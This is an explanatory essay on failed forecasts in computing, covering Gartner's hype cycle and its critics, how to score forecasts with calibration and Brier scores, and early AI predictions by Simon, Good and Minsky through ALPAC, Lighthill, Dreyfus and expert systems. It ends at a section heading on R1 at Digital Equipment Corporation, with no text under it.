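# Hype and failed forecasts in computing, from thinking machines to minds on CD-ROM

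## What a technology forecast claims, and what a hype cycle is

A technology forecast is a statement about what a technology will later be able to do, or how many people will use it. A timeline forecast also gives a time, which can be a date, a range or a probability by a date. Since the 1950s, researchers, companies and journalists have set near dates for machines that think, and since the 1980s for human minds copied into computers. In most cases where the date has passed, the technology had not arrived by then. More than once, disappointment caused funding and interest in artificial intelligence to fall for years, a period researchers call an AI winter. Whether a given forecast failed, and how badly, depends on what the forecaster claimed, which is often harder to determine than it seems.

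### The parts of a forecast

The research and advisory firm Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value and weak risk controls. Agentic AI systems carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Gartner published the forecast, which has not come due yet, on 1 October 2026 in *The Latest Gartner Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Gartner, 2026).

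A complete forecast has five parts: a capability or event, a date, a probability, any conditions, and a resolution criterion, which is the observable test that settles whether the forecast came true. Gartner gives the event (cancellation) and the date, but no probability. The 40% is a share of projects, and Gartner does not state how confident it is that the share will pass 40%. The causes act as a loose condition, but it is unclear whether a cancellation counts if a company drops a project because a newer model has made it pointless.

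Gartner's forecast has no resolution criterion. Gartner does not say who will count the projects, how to tell a cancelled project from one that a company renames or folds into another, or whether a pilot that three employees ran for a month counts as a project. In January 2028 a defender could produce a survey with 45% cancelled and a critic could produce one with 25%, and each would be right by their own count. A version that anyone could check would ask 500 named companies to list their agentic AI projects this December, and forecast with 75% probability that the same companies will list more than 40% of those projects as stopped, for any reason, in January 2028.

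Two weeks later Gartner issued another forecast with different gaps. If AI providers keep up their present pace of capital spending, more than $3.5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure "could be exposed to impairment" by the end of 2030, according to a Gartner (2026) press release. (An asset is impaired when it has lost value and needs writing down.) The date and the condition are clear, and Gartner stated the condition in advance, as a forecaster should. If providers slow their spending, the forecast lapses rather than fails. But because Gartner wrote only that the spending "could" be exposed, it can take credit for a warning if the write-downs come without having been wrong if they don't.

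Forecasters can also move their dates. In 2015 Gartner expected self-driving cars to become mainstream in five to ten years, and in 2016 it changed this to more than ten, as Analytics India Magazine noted at the time. It is reasonable to revise a forecast when the evidence changes, but "more than ten years" has no upper limit, so cars that arrive late can never count against it. The 2015 forecast can be checked because its range ended in 2025. If a forecast is regularly revised and only the latest version is kept, it will never be overdue.

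### Four claims that pass for one

Even with a date and a probability, a sentence such as "computers will do this by 2040" may carry any of four claims:

- The thing is possible in principle, meaning that no law of nature rules it out. No date follows from this.
- Hardware that is fast and cheap enough will exist. Forecasters can often extrapolate a trend to get a date here, but the trend leaves open whether anyone will know what program to run on the machine.
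- Somebody will have a working prototype, which may work only in a laboratory or under conditions that its builders chose.
- Many people will use the technology as a matter of routine.

A technology can take a long time to get from prototype to routine use. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) gives several examples. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, took 10 to 15 years to spread from research groups to mainstream developers, partly because developers had to learn new skills and working processes. Bluetooth headsets were on sale in 2002 but cost $200, though the chip inside was likely to end up costing about $5. Some obstacles have little to do with whether the technology works. Smart cards need shops with readers, and digital signatures need regulation.

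A forecaster who merges these claims can go wrong without noticing, typically by using a hardware trend to predict a date for widespread use. People who score forecasts make a similar mistake when they judge a forecast that a prototype would exist by some year to be false because hardly anybody owned one that year.

### Hit rate and calibration

There are two common ways to grade a forecaster whose forecasts are clear enough to score. The hit rate is the share of forecasts that came true by their dates. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster stated match how often the events happened. If she is well calibrated, about three in ten of the events she put at 30% will happen.

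Suppose three people forecast the same twenty events, and eleven of the events happen. Ana gives ten events an 80% chance, and eight of those happen. She gives the other ten a 30% chance, and three of those happen. Ben gives all twenty a 95% chance, and Carla gives all twenty 55%. The last column of the table gives each person's Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

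| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Events the forecaster should expect | Events that happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% for ten, 30% for ten | 11 | 11 | 0.185 |
| Ben | 95% for all | 19 | 11 | 0.408 |
| Carla | 55% for all | 11 | 11 | 0.248 |

Ana, Ben and Carla all have a hit rate of 55%, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Ben is badly calibrated. Ana and Carla are both perfectly calibrated, but Carla's forecasts are little help to anyone choosing between the events, and the Brier score reflects this.

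One missed date is only weak evidence that Ana is overconfident if she gave it a 30% chance, because she thought a miss was 70% likely. Suppose you think it equally likely that her 30% events happen three times in ten, as she claims, or only once in ten. The chance that one of them fails to happen is 0.7 if she is calibrated and 0.9 if she is overconfident, so a single miss raises the probability that she is overconfident from 50% to about 56%. Ten misses out of ten would move the odds from 1:1 to about 12:1, since 0.9¹⁰ divided by 0.7¹⁰ is about 12.

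The same calculation for Ben uses the alternative that his 95% events happen only 55% of the time. A single miss has a chance of 0.05 if he is calibrated and 0.45 if he is not, which gives odds of 9:1 against him. One miss therefore counts against a confident forecaster nearly as much as ten count against a cautious one. This is why a forecast that says "will", with no number, is hard to grade. If "will" means near-certainty, a miss counts heavily against the speaker, but he can always reply that he never meant it that strongly.

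Ten failed forecasts count as ten separate failures only if the forecasts were independent. If they all depended on one assumption, such as that faster chips would be enough, they would succeed or fail together, and scoring them would test only that assumption.

### Gartner's hype cycle

When a technology is late, people in the industry often answer with a curve. On this view early excitement always overshoots, disappointment follows, and the technology then recovers and spreads, so that disappointment is a stage on the way to success. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, drew the curve in 1995, and Gartner has published hype cycle charts ever since. The idea that hype comes before maturity was not wholly new, and Linden and Fenn credit Howard Fosdick, among others, with having noted it. Their 2003 report sets out five phases:

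1. Technology Trigger. A breakthrough, a public demonstration or a press release draws attention. Usually there are only laboratory prototypes.
2. Peak of Inflated Expectations. Mass media take up the subject and start-ups crowd in. The first products are expensive and need a lot of customising, and as buyers push them to their limits the bad press begins.
3. Trough of Disillusionment. Some early trials fail in public, the media lose interest, and vendors merge or go under. The survivors go on improving their products.
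4. Slope of Enlightenment. Second- and third-generation products appear and a wider range of companies learn what the technology is good for. At the start of the slope adoption is often well below 5% of the potential market.
5. Plateau of Productivity. Mainstream adoption takes off, typically when about 30% of the target audience has adopted the technology or is doing so.

The 2003 report plots "visibility" on the vertical axis and "maturity" on the horizontal axis. Visibility is hard to define. Linden and Fenn write that media speculation drives the first part of the curve and that gains in performance and adoption drive the second, so the height of the line represents press attention on the left and something closer to real use on the right. Heights also cannot be compared between technologies, because each has its own scale. A niche networking technique at its peak may get less attention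 than a famous technology in its trough.

Gartner's analysts place a technology on the curve by consensus. Early on they go mainly by the level of hype, and later they give more weight to maturity, performance and adoption. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* lists stock market activity, media citations and client enquiries among the inputs. Gartner now calls the result "an objective map", which overstates the objectivity of a consensus judgment with no published formula. A technology can be at different points on the curve for different uses. In 2003 speech recognition was on the slope for call centres and in the trough for desktop computers.

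Even by Gartner's account, not all technologies follow the curve. "Fast-track" technologies, such as instant messaging, go through in two to four years and skip the peak and the trough. "Normal" ones take five to eight years, and "long-fuse" ones take a decade or two. "Phoenix" technologies loop between enthusiasm and disappointment, and Linden and Fenn give artificial intelligence as an example. "Ghost" technologies work but find too few buyers. Others go extinct before the plateau. These categories are sensible descriptions, but together they cover nearly every possible outcome, so the model is hard to refute with any single case. One can still ask how often technologies follow the standard path.

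### Tests of the model

In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) examined how Gartner had treated the 46 technologies on its charts for the energy and utility sector from 2003 to 2009. For three of these (tidal power, photovoltaic generation, and a method of turning coal into gas before burning it), they gathered outside data, counting news articles to measure visibility and search requests to measure user interest. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach". Three technologies in one sector are too few to show how common hype cycles are, and the criticism is mostly about method. Steinert and Leifer wanted Gartner to adopt an explicit mathematical model so that analysts could calculate a technology's position on the curve.

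In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found "incongruences" in the firm's reports. They proposed that researchers keep studying hype by looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within the older life-cycle models of technology. They left open whether Gartner's curve was worth keeping.

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, wondered whether anyone had checked the old charts. A quick search turned up nothing useful, so he checked them himself in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Of the technologies on the first chart, from 1995, object-oriented programming had become commonplace, "emergent computing" had disappeared, and speech recognition, which had looked nearly finished, took decades longer to mature. Mullany concluded that people believe in the pattern because they remember technologies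 emerging more neatly than they did. He also wrote that the "median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle", in a passage that the critic David Gerard quotes on his blog. Gerard adds that the smartphone appeared on the slope in 2006, apparently without having been at the peak.

The most relevant figures come from The Economist's 2024 article *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, which extended Mullany's work with Gartner's placements and its own calculations. The article estimates that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide adoption. Of the technologies that fall into the trough, six in ten do not recover. The article also names technologies that spread without a bust (cloud computing, social media and, so far, solar power) and some that went bust and have not come back, including Web3 and the 3D printer in every home.

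The article's exact shares are open to doubt because it gives no sample size and relies on Gartner's consensus placements, which Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania calls "vibe-based data" in the same piece. The count also probably overstates permanent failure somewhat. Gartner's Raskino told The Irish Times that a cycle can last anywhere from 10 to 30 years, so a technology that entered the trough in 2015 may still climb out. Even so, the overstatement would have to be very large for the popular version of the model to hold. If the estimate is even roughly right, a technology's position in the trough is weak evidence that it will recover and equally weak evidence that it is finished.

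### A guide to expectations

Gartner's defenders can answer that nobody needs to make the claim being tested. Fenn later described the cycle as "really an observation we were seeing with technology" (quoted in Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle*, 2022). In Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, a speaker says that a technology "might" eventually reach the plateau. Linden and Fenn's advice also does not require every technology to recover. They tell companies not to buy a technology just because it is fashionable, or ignore it just because it has gone out of fashion. They call the curve a "useful educational tool" and recommend other methods for ranking technologies. The curve holds up well enough as a reminder that press attention is a poor measure of readiness.

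But Gartner has also used the hype cycle to forecast how technologies will develop. In the same 2003 report, it wrote that "most technologies will inevitably progress through the pattern", reasoning that people are the constant in the equation. Its methodology page still offers clients a view of how a technology "will evolve over time". The counts by Mullany and The Economist are fair evidence against that forecast.

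Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, first appeared on Gartner's chart for emerging technologies in 2020 and was past the peak by August 2024, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). It was in the trough on the 2025 chart for artificial intelligence, which BigDATAwire (2025) linked to stalled projects and to a Gartner finding that only 43% of organisations considered their data ready for AI. Gartner still placed it "clearly" in the trough for 2026, but expected the market for generative AI models to grow by 117% that year, as reported in TechCentral.ie's *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*. A technology can therefore be in the Trough of Disillusionment while its market more than doubles, which makes sense only if the curve tracks mood rather than money or capability.

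A technology's position on the hype cycle also depends on its label. In September 2026 Gartner's Japanese branch put "frontier AI", its name for the most advanced models, at the Peak of Inflated Expectations, as ITmedia (2026) reported. Those models are mostly generative, so much the same technology was at the peak as "frontier AI" and in the trough as "generative AI".

In the 2025 chart, Gartner also forecast that generative AI would reach the plateau in about two to five years, according to Jikguard's *Gen AI disillusionment looms, according to Gartner's 2025 Hype Cycle report*, which puts the arrival between 2027 and 2030. A separate 2026 chart covered 30 generative AI technologies and placed none of them on the plateau. Yet Gartner also judged that applications such as coding assistants had already won more than half of their target market, according to ServerNews, a Russian trade site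 citing The Register. Under the 2003 rule of thumb that the plateau starts at about 30% adoption, those applications should already have been on it. Checking the two-to-five-year forecast in 2030 will require knowing which threshold Gartner meant.

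## The first forecasts of thinking machines, 1956 to 1973

Several early forecasts about artificial intelligence are easier to check than Gartner's, because the forecasters said plainly what would happen and within how many years. The proposal that gave the field its name is harder to score. In August 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, proposed a summer study of "artificial intelligence" with Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, the founder of information theory. Ten people would spend two months of 1956 trying to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) thought that "a significant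 advance can be made in one or more of these problems" over the summer.

Taken literally, this is a small claim, since one advance on one problem would have satisfied it. The four proposers did not define "significant". Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, read it more broadly, as a forecast that the listed tasks would be fairly easy, and call that forecast very wrong. McCarthy probably hoped for more than he wrote. Fifty years later he said that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes the remark from a history of the field.

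In the proposal, McCarthy and his co-authors allowed that computers might be too slow and have too little memory for some of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of existing machines. The IBM 701, which Rochester had helped design, had 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes. Armstrong and colleagues point out that anyone who expected intelligence from such a machine was assuming that most of the brain's processing is wasted, though nobody in 1955 could show that this was false.

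### Simon's four predictions

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist who later won a Nobel prize, spoke at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written the talk with Allen Newell, with whom he built some of the first AI programs, and Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published it the next year. The predictions, most of which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints in full, were that within ten years:

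- a computer "will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition";
- a digital computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
- a computer will compose music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value";
- most psychological theories will be computer programs, or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs", in the full wording that Gigerenzer and Goldstein give.

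Simon added that the range of problems machines could handle would become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". This was a forecast of human-level AI, but he dated it only to "a visible future", so the ten-year deadline does not apply to it.

The chess forecast failed. Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine* records that IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match that ended on 11 May 1997. That was thirty-nine and a half years after the talk. In *Herbert A. Simon*, a 1994 interview for the magazine Omni, Stewart asked Simon about the forecast. Simon said he was off "by a factor of four" and that it would take 40 years, which proved correct. His excuse was that he had expected a huge increase in work on computer chess that never came, but he had not stated that condition in 1957.

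Simon told Stewart that the other three predictions had all come true on time, apart from a possible quibble about the word "most" in the one on psychology. His scoring is generous, because he restated the mathematical forecast as the proof of a "significant" theorem and dropped the requirements that the theorem be new and that the computer discover it. He also didn't name any theorem. He and Newell had already written a program, the Logic Theorist, that found proofs, but its theorems came from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*.

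In 1994, Simon counted the music forecast as true because he had played computer-composed pieces to several professional musicians without identifying them, and they found the music "aesthetically interesting". But in the 1957 talk he had used almost the same words, citing "a competent judge", about music that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing. By his 1994 test, the prediction was close to true when he made it. The original wording set a much higher standard, requiring acceptance by critics and considerable value.

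The prediction about psychology was wrong because it said "most". Simon could point to his own General Problem Solver and "a number of others", which is far short of a majority of the theories in the discipline. Gigerenzer and Goldstein note that psychologists criticized the speech heavily. In a 1998 email preserved in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon still called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in an equivalent position he would make them again.

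Sceptics about computer chess were wrong too. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes the recollection of a chess expert who laughed at Simon's forecast because he "knew too much about chess". He was right that ten years was too soon. In the 1970s, the chess player David Levy speculated that no program would earn the title of International Master, two ranks below world champion, before the end of the century, and wrote that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* quotes this forecast beside a 1979 interview in which Levy had changed his mind. Deep Blue beat the world champion more than two years before the century ended.

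### Good and Minsky

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, made more complete forecasts. In 1959 he thought it "odds on" that someone would build a really useful artificial brain within a hundred years. If so, he guessed that it would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until sometime between 1972 and 1989. He expected an "explosion" once a machine could design a better one, with people handing all the problems of science and technology over to machines.

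By 1962 he thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, but one with that of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than the baby machine. He guessed 1978 as the date for the whole sequence, at a cost between about $50 million and $5 billion. In 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, would exist before the end of the century. In 1970 he gave the date as "c. 1994 ± 10".

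Good's central date in 1970 was sixteen years later than the one he gave in 1962. The two targets differ slightly, but the 1970 range begins in 1984, after his earlier date. To his credit, he revised his forecast publicly. His 1965 forecast was also cautious enough that the miss is weak evidence about his calibration.

Minsky was vaguer in 1961, when he was 33 and said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He died in 2016 without having seen this, but the forecast wasn't false, because he had said only that it "may" happen. In 1967 he was firmer, writing that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation lasts 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997.

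| Forecast | Came due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simon 1957: world chess champion | 1967 | Missed; happened in 1997 |
| Simon 1957: important new theorem | 1967 | Missed, unless someone can name a theorem that qualifies |
| Simon 1957: music that critics value | 1967 | True only on a weaker test than the one he stated |
| Simon 1957: most psychological theories | 1967 | Missed |
| Simon 1960: machines able to do any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
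| Good 1959: useful artificial brain | 1972–1989 | Missed |
| Good 1962: intelligence explosion | 1978 | Missed |
| Good 1965: ultraintelligent machine, over 50% | End of 2000 | Did not happen |
| Good 1970: ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Missed |
| Minsky 1961: machines "may" surpass us | His lifetime | Cannot fail as worded |
| Minsky 1967: AI "substantially solved" | About 1992–1997 | Missed |

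These eleven forecasts are not independent, because three men made all of them, each man repeated himself, and all three expected programs to become more general quickly.

### Two famous quotations

In 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", one of the best-known forecasts in the history of AI. Muehlhauser read the surrounding passage and found that Simon was discussing which jobs people would still hold in 1980. Simon expected them to keep the work in which they had the greatest comparative advantage: handling rough terrain and objects, operating earth-moving equipment, some unstructured problem solving, and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser concludes that it is not so clear that Simon meant human-level AI.

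Read in context, Simon's forecast is less extreme but still wrong. Comparative advantage is the economic principle that each party should do the work at which it is relatively best, even if one party is better at everything. Suppose a machine files 100 documents in an hour to a clerk's 10, and repairs four roofs in a month to a roofer's two. The machine is ten times better at filing but only twice as good at roofing, so as long as machines are scarce, people should repair the roofs. Simon's list of remaining jobs is therefore compatible with machines that can do all of them. He did not forecast that people would have nothing left to do by 1980, but he wrongly forecast that machines would be technologically capable of any human work by then.

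Later writers have dropped the context and sometimes changed the date. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes Simon as promising these machines "by 1985", probably because a 1965 book reprinted the essay. The same article attributes to Minsky, without a source, the claim that within ten years computers wouldn't even keep us as pets.

The other quotation may not be genuine. In November 1970 Life magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", which would reach genius level a few months later. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought 15 years more likely.

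According to two historians whom Muehlhauser cites, Minsky denied the quotation at once and wrote a rebuttal. He later called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said Darrach described demonstrations he had never seen and that many direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context". The article also misspells Shakey's name, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and claims that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

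Minsky's later account of his beliefs is less well supported than his denial. He recalled sharing McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing it dates from 1981. The 1967 sentence, from Minsky's own published writing, is optimistic enough to show what he expected. The Life quotation should not count as a forecast by Minsky, though people still use it as one. Armstrong and colleagues themselves cite Darrach's article for the claim that AI is "just around the corner".

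### From small problems to large ones

Simon based his predictions on programs that existed. Besides the Logic Theorist, he mentioned one that had learned to tell two printed characters apart, one that designed small electric motors, one that played fair checkers and several that played rudimentary chess. He warned his audience that such examples were "still very few". He was impressed that some of these programs worked without a procedure guaranteed to succeed. They used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to search selectively among possible answers, and he believed that people think in the same way. If so, the same method should extend to the problems executives solve by judgment, and from there to everything else.

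In a 1983 history quoted by Muehlhauser, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck write that the first AI researchers expected to find the principles of all intelligent behaviour in chess as easily as anywhere else, and then to apply them to other areas. By that reasoning, a program that played great chess would have been most of the way to a general intelligence.

Small successes are hard to extend because of combinatorial explosion, in which each step multiplies the number of possibilities. Simon explained this to Stewart using chess. If a player has perhaps 20 possible moves and the opponent has 20 replies to each, there are 400 possible sequences, and the player's next move brings the total to 8,000.

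The same arithmetic applies to a program that looks for proofs. Suppose it can apply any of ten rules at each step and checks a million sequences of steps per second, much faster than any computer of 1957 could. Suppose also that good heuristics cut the ten options to the three most promising.

| Length of proof | Sequences with ten options | Time | Sequences with three options | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
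| 3 steps | 1,000 | 0.001 seconds | 27 | Under 0.0001 seconds |
| 6 steps | 1 million | 1 second | 729 | Under 0.001 seconds |
| 20 steps | 10²⁰ | 3.2 million years | 3.5 billion | 58 minutes |
| 40 steps | 10⁴⁰ | 3 × 10²⁶ years | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 385,000 years |

The program would find proofs of three and six steps within a second, with or without heuristics. At 20 steps, the heuristics would look like a great success to a researcher, because they cut the time from millions of years to an hour. At 40 steps, the program would again take far too long, even with the heuristics. Faster hardware would not help much, since a computer a thousand times faster adds three steps without the heuristics and about six with them.

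The early researchers knew about the combinatorial explosion. The Dartmouth proposal already calls it inefficient to try all possible answers in order, and Simon's remedy was heuristics, or rules for narrowing the search. He wrongly assumed the rules that worked on small problems would also work on larger ones. To do so, the rules have to become more selective as the problem grows, which takes a great deal of knowledge about the subject.

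Simon and his colleague Bill Chase later helped to show how much knowledge chess requires. They gave players five seconds to look at a position from a real game. A grandmaster could then put back 24 or 25 pieces correctly, and a weekend player six or seven. When the pieces were arranged at random, the grandmaster did little better than the weekend player. Grandmasters choose good moves quickly because they have learned a vast number of chess patterns, and that knowledge doesn't help with translating Russian or running a company. This result is strong evidence against the idea that chess contains the core of intelligence.

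Deep Blue also counts against it, since the program became the best chess player in the world but could not do much else. It relied largely on brute force, rapidly examining enormous numbers of positions. In the obituary *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, Gobet recalls that Simon was pleased his prediction had finally come true but disappointed that heuristic search had not achieved it.

### What other specialists expected

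Simon, Good and Minsky were unusual in publishing forecasts. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no view on how soon human-level AI would come. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it, so the published forecasts may overstate how optimistic the field was.

Shannon, who had co-written the Dartmouth proposal, was doubtful by 1961. At a panel discussion that year he argued that one machine can imitate another only if someone can describe the other exactly, and that nobody could describe the brain that way. He suspected that pattern recognition and translation would need a different kind of computer, one in which large groups of components work together and no single one has a simple function. Two years later he wrote that the question of what to do if machines became smarter than people was "a long way in the future",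 if it ever arose.

At the same panel, Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, with the right program, could read printed letters faster than a person, but he didn't say when this would happen. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories and made no claim to expertise in computing, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

In the first survey of specialists, in 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence said when they expected computers with adult human-level intelligence. Within 20 years was the answer of 27%, while 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said later than that (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding). No such computer existed by 1992 or by 2022, so the first two groups were wrong.

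Nearly three-quarters of the respondents expected to wait more than 20 years. Nobody asked them how confident they were, so the survey cannot show whether they were well calibrated. They had already seen the first deadlines pass, so their answers are a poor guide to what they would have said in 1960.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation was one of the first fields where researchers lost funding because of a missed forecast. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed the press a computer that translated about 60 Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, so the demonstrators had to choose sentences it could translate. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, said that machine translation in important fields might well be a reality in five years, perhaps three.

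In 1963 Shannon described the results of machine translation as "only mediocre", though good enough for a reader to get the general idea. He thought first-rate translation would require a computer to have some notion of what the text meant, and that this would be a formidable step.

A larger vocabulary makes a translation program more useful, but it also makes translation harder, because common words have several translations. If each word in a ten-word sentence has three, there are 59,049 possible combinations, even before word order is taken into account. People discard nearly all of them without noticing, because they know what the sentence is about. The Georgetown program avoided this problem by covering only a small part of the language.

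In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the US National Academy of Sciences had set up, reported that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text, and none is in immediate prospect". According to the textbook history by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that Muehlhauser quotes, the US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. The committee was right about 1966, and its forecast covered only the near future. Translation programs eventually became useful.

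### The Lighthill report and the first winter

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill published a critical report on AI research, and because of it the British government stopped funding the field at all but two universities. At about the same time DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, reduced its spending on AI, partly out of disappointment with the field and partly because Congress had told it to favor research with a military mission over basic science.

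Many histories date the first AI winter from these events, but historians disagree about when it began and whether it happened at all. Russell and Norvig describe 1966 to 1973 as "a dose of reality". Their account starts with ALPAC and includes a 1969 book in which Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks, programs loosely modelled on nerve cells, could not do certain things. Funding for neural network research then almost disappeared. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher and historian of the field, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because promising applications kept overall funding up. Danny Hillis remembered "explosive growth" at the MIT laboratory in 1974, and noticed the gloom only when he returned as a graduate student a few years later.

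These accounts mostly concern different people. A translation researcher in Washington lost funding in 1966, a neural network researcher after 1969, and a British university department in 1973, while an MIT student in 1974 saw nothing wrong. Yearly funding figures for the whole field might show whether the total ever fell, but Muehlhauser did not collect them. The evidence fits several separate cuts better than a single winter with a start date. The historians agree more closely about expectations. On Muehlhauser's reading, most AI researchers had realised by the early to mid-1970s that human-level AI would be much harder than they had thought.

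Simon rejected even that, telling Stewart that the story of an early burst followed by long disappointment was a myth and that the amount of published research showed steady progress over 35 years. But a field can publish more every year without getting closer to a particular goal.

### Dreyfus and the alchemists

Simon blamed the myth on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote the report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* in 1965 for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. Dreyfus argued that AI research followed a cycle in which researchers had an early success with a simple task, made grand claims, met unexpected difficulties and became disappointed. He expected the optimism of 1965 to end the same way.

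One reason he gave was that people use context to resolve ambiguous language. In "he saw the bank from the boat", a listener knows from the rest of the conversation which kind of bank is meant, and nobody had shown how to write down rules for that. Another was that people recognise objects largely through unconscious processes, not by working through a list of features. If human thought does not consist of following explicit rules, a program made of explicit rules may do well on a tidy problem without being a first step towards general intelligence.

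Armstrong and colleagues find much of Dreyfus's report "astoundingly prescient", and Muehlhauser, who expected to side with Dreyfus's critics until he read it, judges it largely correct for roughly the right reasons. They are right about language and context but give him too much credit on chess. Armstrong and colleagues count his view that decent chess programs were still far off as a success, but by 1967 a program at MIT could beat most casual players, and it beat Dreyfus when he played it.

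Dreyfus overreached most in his conclusion, where he wrote that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near", that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run researchers would have to think of "non-digital automata". Armstrong and colleagues answer that digital computers now translate most passages at least understandably and beat human champions at Jeopardy!, a quiz show that depends on ambiguous clues. Muehlhauser reads Dreyfus more narrowly. Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer", but other passages make clear that he meant one running the rule-based programs of his day. That narrower claim has held up well, since researchers needed new methods to get past the problems he described. His loose wording partly caused the confusion between it and the broader claim about all digital computers, which was wrong.

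AI researchers mostly ignored the report. When they answered, Muehlhauser writes, they often misrepresented Dreyfus in ways anyone could detect by checking the original. His tone and the chess match gave them an excuse. Daniel Crevier, a historian of AI, thought researchers might have acted on some of the criticisms much earlier if Dreyfus had been less aggressive.

Armstrong and colleagues think a reasonable person in 1965 would still have sided with the researchers, because Dreyfus was an outsider with no relevant expertise contradicting the experts. The choice was easier than this suggests, because Shannon, who had better credentials than Simon or Minsky, had said in public four years earlier that computers of the existing kind might be wrong for the job. Muehlhauser guesses that he might well have believed the forecasts after under 15 hours of study, mostly talking to optimists, but would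 probably have come closer to Shannon's view after more than 40. He adds that anyone reading Dreyfus now knows how the next fifty years turned out.

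## Expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1980 to 1993

Simon had hoped that the same rules of thumb would work on every kind of problem. In the 1970s many AI researchers gave up on this and wrote programs with a lot of knowledge about one narrow subject. Companies began to use these programs, called expert systems, around 1980. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to the history by Russell and Norvig that Muehlhauser quotes, but the boom was over by the early 1990s.

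### How an expert system works

An expert system consists of a set of if-then rules, a store of facts about the current case, and a program called an interpreter that applies the rules to the facts. Suppose a computer manufacturer wants to check customers' orders and writes three rules:

1. If a disk drive has no controller, add a controller and connect the drive to it.
2. If a controller has no slot and a cabinet has a free one, put the controller there.
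3. If a controller has no slot and no cabinet has a free one, add a cabinet.

A customer orders a disk drive and a processor in a cabinet with no room to spare. At first only rule 1 fits the facts, so the program adds a controller. The controller needs a slot and there are none, so rule 3 applies and the program adds a second cabinet. Then rule 2 applies and the program puts the controller in the new cabinet. After that no rule fits, so the program stops.

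The facts, not a programmer, determined that the program used the rules in the order 1, 3, 2. An engineer could therefore often add a fourth rule without rewriting the first three, which was much of the attraction.

But if the manufacturer starts selling a disk drive with a built-in controller, rule 1 will add a second controller that the customer doesn't need. And no rule covers tape drives, so if someone orders one, the program will stop without connecting it or warning anyone, whereas a clerk who had never seen one would ask a colleague.

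### R1 at Digital Equipment Corporation

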